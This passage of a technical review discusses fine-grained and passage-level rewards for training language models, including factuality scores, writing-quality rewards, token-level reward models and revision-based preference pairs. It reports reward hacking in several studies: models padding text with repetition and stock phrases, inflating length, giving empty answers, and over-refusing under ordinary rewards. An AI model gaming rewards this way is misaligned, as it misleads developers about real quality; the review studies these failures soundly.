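| 50 claims, 40 supported | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.16 |

For the last answer, adding a claim would raise the expected reward only if the claim had more than about a 70% chance of being supported. This is much stricter than F1@K, which encouraged guesses with a 35% chance in the earlier example. A larger λ would lower the threshold, so the developer still chooses how much inaccuracy to accept for more detail.

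The original VeriScore was also too slow, taking about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. Across six test sets, training lowered the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points on average and raised the number of supported ones by 23%. A judge preferred the new answers at least as often as the starting model's. But VeriScore was used for both the reward and the test, so part of the gain may come from the model favoring facts that are easy to look up.

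The checker labels individual claims, but training uses only the totals. The training algorithm, GRPO, raises or lowers the probability of all the sentences in an answer together, as DPO does. VeriScore records which sentence each claim came from, so a developer could apply the penalty to that sentence, but this method doesn't.

An even coarser reward may work better. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an answer earns 1 if a checker finds no conflict with retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any. The paper reports that this reduced false statements more than DPO or reinforcement learning with VeriScore did, while the answers stayed informative. It calls the VeriScore reward "dense" because the score has many possible values, but both rewards are given once per answer. The yes-or-no reward may work better because it penalises conflicts with the evidence but not claims that the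 evidence doesn't mention.

This reward is less obviously suited to very long answers. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of conflicting with a document, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 100 claims passes 13%. If a model samples eight 100-claim answers, all eight fail about a third of the time, and the reward then doesn't distinguish between them. The model could also pass more often by writing less. In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* still used this reward and the VeriScore reward as the baselines for its method.

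*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts for each question in advance. It combines the checklist with a preference reward for readability and a penalty for excessive length. Chen and colleagues instead had to reward their model for detail, so the right correction depends on whether the other rewards favor shorter or longer answers.

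### When the reward is for good writing

Essays and stories often have few claims to check, so researchers train on a score for the quality of the whole text. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared several such scores on questions and writing tasks whose reference answers averaged 185 words. One score came from a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference pairs. Another came from PrefBERT, a model one twentieth that size that they trained on 19,000 ratings from 1 to 5. PrefBERT scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which the larger model does not use.

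| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-3B | Average words | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Preference model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with the reference | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |

The preference model's score rose with answer length, and by training step 60 the answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as those from the model trained with PrefBERT, but people rated them below the untrained model's, so a developer relying on GPT-4 would have missed the problem. PrefBERT's reference answers may have helped by showing how long a good answer is.

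Four of the researchers provided the human ratings, which cover 150 prompts. The raters didn't know which model had written an answer, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is below its reported average on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. The length reward depends on a target range, which another model predicts from the prompt. For a 3,000-word essay, the range might be 2,700 to 3,300 words. A text within the range earns 1, and a shorter one earns its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would earn 0.5. Above the upper limit, the reward falls gradually.

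Two more rewards cover writing quality and format. A model trained on preference pairs scores writing quality, and the format reward includes a penalty for repetition. The researchers rescale each reward within a group of texts written for the same prompt, so that none dominates because its numbers are larger, and then average the three. Rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If the texts in a group earn between 0.98 and 1 for length, that gap can count as much as a large gap in writing quality.

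The finished model, LongWriter-Zero, had an Elo rating of 1,447 on the researchers' own set of 100 writing tasks, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 1,343. The same base model trained on example texts instead reached only 964. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge for these ratings and also the starting point for the writing reward model, so the two may favor the same kinds of writing. Other evidence is more independent. GPT-4.1 preferred LongWriter-Zero to each of six strong models on at least 62% of prompts, and human annotators also preferred it to the two models they compared it with, though with more ties. The rewards don't explain the whole result, because the model also had extra pretraining on books and learned to plan before writing. With neither, the rating was 668.

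None of the three rewards measures factual accuracy, which the researchers list as a limitation. They also saw the model exploit the rewards. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", added impressive terms that the text didn't need, and reached the target length by repeating earlier passages with slight changes. An annotator could mark where each of these faults occurs, but none of the three rewards includes that information.

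### Dense rewards without passage labels

Marking passages is expensive, so some researchers try to get dense rewards from ordinary preference pairs. *RED* (Li and colleagues, 2024) spreads a reward model's score for the whole answer over its tokens, without changing the reward model or adding a training step. This can improve the timing of rewards, but the reward model may still favor the wrong qualities in an answer.

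In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the reward model itself. They trained it to write the chosen answer when given the rejected one, and to copy the chosen answer unchanged. To score a new answer, they compare it with what this model would write. Suppose the answer is "The bridge opened in 1887 and replaced a ferry", and the model would change only the year. If each word is one token, the two versions differ by one token.

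| Tokens | Score for each | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge opened in | +1 | The model would write the same |
| 1887 | −1 | The model would write 1878 |
| and replaced a ferry | 0 | They match, but come after the first difference |

No annotator has marked the year. The model can correct it only if it has learned when the bridge opened, and preference pairs are unlikely to teach it that. The model can more easily learn to replace an insult or a dangerous instruction, because similar ones appear in many pairs.

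The researchers tested the token scores as rewards in two ways, either giving each token its own score or giving the sum of the scores at the end. Comparing the two shows how much of the gain comes from the timing of the rewards. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Reward | Dialogue summaries | Safety of replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
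| Gemma 2B | Ordinary reward model | 61% | 59% |
| | New model, total at the end | 80% | 71% |
| | New model, token by token | 83% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary reward model | 54% | 60% |
| | New model, total at the end | 78% | 64% |
| | New model, token by token | 81% | 81% |

For summaries, nearly all the gain came from the new reward model, and timing added only 3 points. For safety, timing added 17 points with both models. With the ordinary reward, the models learned to refuse requests, which made them much less helpful. The token scores largely prevented this. They also kept summaries close to their original length, while the ordinary reward made summaries about 10% longer. The paper prints a "±" value after each win rate, but these values equal p(1 − p), the variance of a single win or loss, so they don't show how precise the rates are.

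Training on negative scores alone can cause the opposite of the length problem in Fine-Grained RLHF. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative scores, Gemma 2B gave empty answers in 68.5% of cases and Llama 2 7B in 86%. If every score is 0 or −1, an empty answer gets the best possible total. Annotations that mark only faults would create the same incentive if a developer turned them into penalties without also rewarding sound passages.

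*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin et al., 2025) scores segments of text instead of single tokens, and adjusts the scores for each segment's position in the answer. It reports competitive results on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three benchmarks judge whole answers, so they can't show whether the low-scoring segments are the ones an annotator would have marked.

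## How do comments on passages become better training pairs?

A developer can also use an annotator's marks to revise the answer, then train the model to prefer the revised version. If the annotator marks "1887" in sentence 6 of answer A, a person or a model changes it to 1878. The two versions form a preference pair, with the original as the rejected answer. The developer assumes the revision is better, so nobody has to choose between them.

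Such a pair gives a clearer signal than two unrelated answers. In the earlier calculation, a 30-sentence answer containing an insult lost only 60% of comparisons with other 30-sentence answers, because the other sentences also varied in quality. If two versions differ only in the insult, the version with the insult always loses. The pair also narrows what DPO trains on. DPO compares the two answers' log-probabilities, which are sums over tokens. The terms for the text before the changed year are identical in both versions and cancel, leaving only the terms for the year and the text after it.

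The model learns nothing from the pair about faults the annotator overlooked, since both versions contain them. The assumption that the revision is better can also be wrong. If the reviser changes one wrong year, 1887, to another, 1879, the model learns to prefer the second error.

### Chains of rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own answers. They gave it the passages their annotators had highlighted as liked or disliked, the annotators' reasons and the source document. The model revised one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and could adjust the surrounding text. If any step changed too much, the researchers discarded the chain of revisions and generated a new one.

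Suppose an annotator marked the insult and the passage about traffic in 1970 in answer B. The first rewrite, B1, removes the insult. The second, B2, also explains that the bridge had reopened. The table shows which pairs each method would use, and the Elo ratings of the trained models according to four human annotators and GPT-4.

| Training | Bridge example (rejected, preferred) | Pairs | Elo: people | Elo: GPT-4 |
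| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | – | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | B, A | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | B, B1 | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | B, B2 | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise rewrites, reduced sample | Some of the pairs below | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise rewrites | B, B1 and B1, B2 | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

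The model trained on stepwise rewrites scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary pairs, which means that people would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. This difference is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. The 22-point lead over full rewrites corresponds to a 53% win rate and is not significant. First edits were significantly worse than stepwise rewrites in GPT-4's ratings but not in people's. The paper gives confidence intervals only for differences from the best model, so it doesn't show whether full rewrites significantly beat ordinary pairs in the human ratings.

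The number of pairs seems to have mattered little, since 277 stepwise pairs did almost as well as all 1,303. First edits may have done worse because they repair only the first marked passage in an answer.

The comparison with ordinary pairs isn't completely even, because the models trained on revisions had first learned to imitate the final rewrites and the model trained on ordinary pairs had not. But imitation alone didn't raise the rating, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

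A more serious limitation is that CH-Wang and colleagues never had the model rewrite its answers without human marks. Simply telling the model to improve its answers might have produced equally good pairs, so the experiment shows that revisions helped but not how much the marks contributed. The experiment also used only 277 annotated answers and one 8-billion-parameter model, and the human ratings come from 263 comparisons on 40 prompts.

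### Why similar answers can make DPO fail

CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training on stepwise pairs could degenerate catastrophically. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred answers.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Lowering the preferred answer by 5 and the rejected one by 15 therefore gives the same loss as raising the preferred answer by 4 and lowering the rejected one by 6. But when both answers become less likely, some other answer must become more likely, because probabilities add up to 1.

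Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

The reason is geometric. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and has another vector for each possible next token. The larger the dot product of the two, the more likely the token. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the first roughly measures agreement. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (−1, 0.5) − (−2, 0) = (1, 0.5), and a step that way changes the scores as follows.

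| Token | Vector | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +1.25 |
| No | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 |
| Never | (−2, 0) | −2.00 |

"No" has gained 1.25 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. The same could happen when the two passages in a pair differ only in a year. The text before the year is identical, so if each year is one token, DPO compares two single tokens at that point, and training could make a third year more likely.

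Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that rewards imitation of the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

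Razin and colleagues measured how similar two answers were by summing the model's internal vectors over all the tokens in each answer and comparing the sums. This measure predicted displacement well, but edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not. They tested edit distance on general preference datasets, where the answers in a pair usually differ throughout, so the result doesn't show that one-passage edits are safe.

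### Losses for revised answers

CH-Wang and colleagues tried several losses and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. For every kind of revision pair this was APO-down, one of two losses introduced by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Here r is DPO's reward, β times the log of the ratio of new to old probability:

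APO-zero = −sigmoid(r(preferred)) + sigmoid(r(rejected))

APO-down = sigmoid(r(preferred)) − sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred answers are better than what the model writes, and APO-down when they are worse. By that rule, APO-zero should have suited CH-Wang and colleagues' revisions, but APO-down did best. In a stepwise chain, B1 still contains a fault and is preferred in one pair but rejected in the next, which might explain why lowering its probability helped. But APO-down also did best on full rewrites, where no answer has both roles, so a developer probably has to test both losses.

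D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also ran the kind of test that CH-Wang and colleagues lacked, using revisions made without human marks. For the first dataset, they had GPT-4-turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging. For the second, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, and for the third, it chose between two of Llama's answers. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

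| Preferred answer | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of the rejected answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| The better of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |

The first two rows are good evidence for revision, because the same strong model wrote the preferred answers in both. But the figures come from the best of 18 versions saved during training, which exaggerates the gains. Revisions with APO-zero gained an average of 2.93 points across those versions. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares whole answers, choosing between two Llama answers gave the largest improvement.

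The revisions were also extensive. Turning an original answer into its revision took 1,108 single-character changes on average, only 12% fewer than turning one of Llama's two answers into the other. The result is therefore weak evidence about pairs that differ in only one passage.

### Rewarding only the changed words

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used smaller edits to train a reward model that scores each token. Their method has annotators minimally edit the worse answer in a pair, but in their experiments Claude-2 made the edits.

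The reward for an answer is the average of its token scores. If both versions have the same length and the unchanged words get the same scores, only the changed words affect the loss. For "The bridge opened in 1887 and replaced a ferry", counting each word as a token, the difference in reward is

(score of 1878 − score of 1887) / 9

In a 600-token answer, the divisor would be 600, so correcting one year would have much less effect on the loss. The method may therefore work less well on long answers unless the developer trains on shorter extracts.

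Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with these rewards and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training data | Reward | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs | Whole answer | 46.5% |
| Edited pairs | Whole answer | 51.2% |
| Edited pairs | Each token | 51.6% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the edited pairs. Token scores added only 0.4 points, which could be chance because each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, but they halved the time that reinforcement learning took. Claude may favour answers from a model trained on Claude-2's edits, and the study had no human judges.

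### Edits by professional writers

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 people with training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models, at about $4 per paragraph. They selected each passage they wanted to change, rewrote or deleted it, and labelled the problem, such as a cliché or an awkward phrase. They made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph.

Writers often chose different passages to edit. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs and averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits, and the average precision of one writer's selections against another's was 0.57. About 30% of the edits other than deletions changed the meaning. This may be fine in fiction, but in factual writing someone would have to check that the new text was true.

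In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, with the writers' quality ratings. On a benchmark of five datasets, the model chose the better of two texts 74% of the time on average. It was right 99.8% of the time on a dataset that compares human with machine writing, but 67% when people had written both texts and 51% on comparisons by ordinary chatbot users. It may partly have learned to recognise machine writing, since a commercial AI detector scored 65% on the same benchmark.

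Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained models to imitate the writers' editing. The model lists the passages in a draft that need work, rewrites each one and puts the new versions into the text. It produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the reward model discarded any that scored below the original draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts from best (1) to worst (3).

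| Text | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| Original draft | 2.26 |
| Randomly chosen edited version | 2.09 |
| Edited version with the highest reward | 1.58 |

The model's marks and edits helped only slightly until the reward model chose among the results. The study didn't compare the model's marks with a writer's on the same drafts. In the 2024 study, writers ranked text edited by people first, text edited by a model second and unedited text last. People may have chosen better passages to edit, rewritten them better or both.

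### Revising the answer before the user sees it

Using comments to edit an answer can improve it without changing the model that wrote it. *HelpSteer3* (2025) collected data for this purpose. Annotators commented on answers, and a separate group revised the answers using the comments. The researchers then trained one model to write comments and another to apply them.

Sachdeva and colleagues used their expert annotations to build a similar system, Error-Informed Refinement. They trained Llama 2 13B to label each sentence of an answer complete or incomplete and to give a reason. About 20% of the model's comments on test answers contained invented web references. The researchers halved this rate by generating 20 sets of comments and keeping the set most consistent with the others. A second model then used these comments to rewrite the answer.

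In a human evaluation of 50 questions from each of three datasets, annotators preferred the refined answers 84% of the time on average. But the comparison was with the datasets' original answers, many of which Reddit users had written, so the result doesn't show that the comments caused the preference.

That comparison uses TIGERScore, an automatic error detector. The table shows the percentage of answers in which it found errors. HaluQuestQA is the researchers' own dataset, ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 contains questions from Reddit.

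| Feedback given to the rewriting model | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriting | 19.6% | 34.8% | 22.9% |
| "Improve the answer" | 1.3% | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| "Make it more complete and accurate" | 1.3% | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Comments from the trained model | 0.7% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Comments from experts | 2.6% | – | – |

Most of the improvement came from just asking for a better answer, though the trained model's comments lowered the error rate by about 2 more points on the two larger datasets. This makes it more important that CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test their rewriting model without marks, since it might also have improved the passages without them.

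Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that their model's comments worked better than the experts', but they tested this on only about 50 HaluQuestQA answers, which they refined three times each. The percentages correspond to one faulty answer out of about 150 with the model's comments and four with the experts'. The trained model marked exactly the same sentences as the experts only 37% of the time. If such different marks led to equally good answers, the rewriting model was probably making general improvements regardless of which sentences the comments pointed to.
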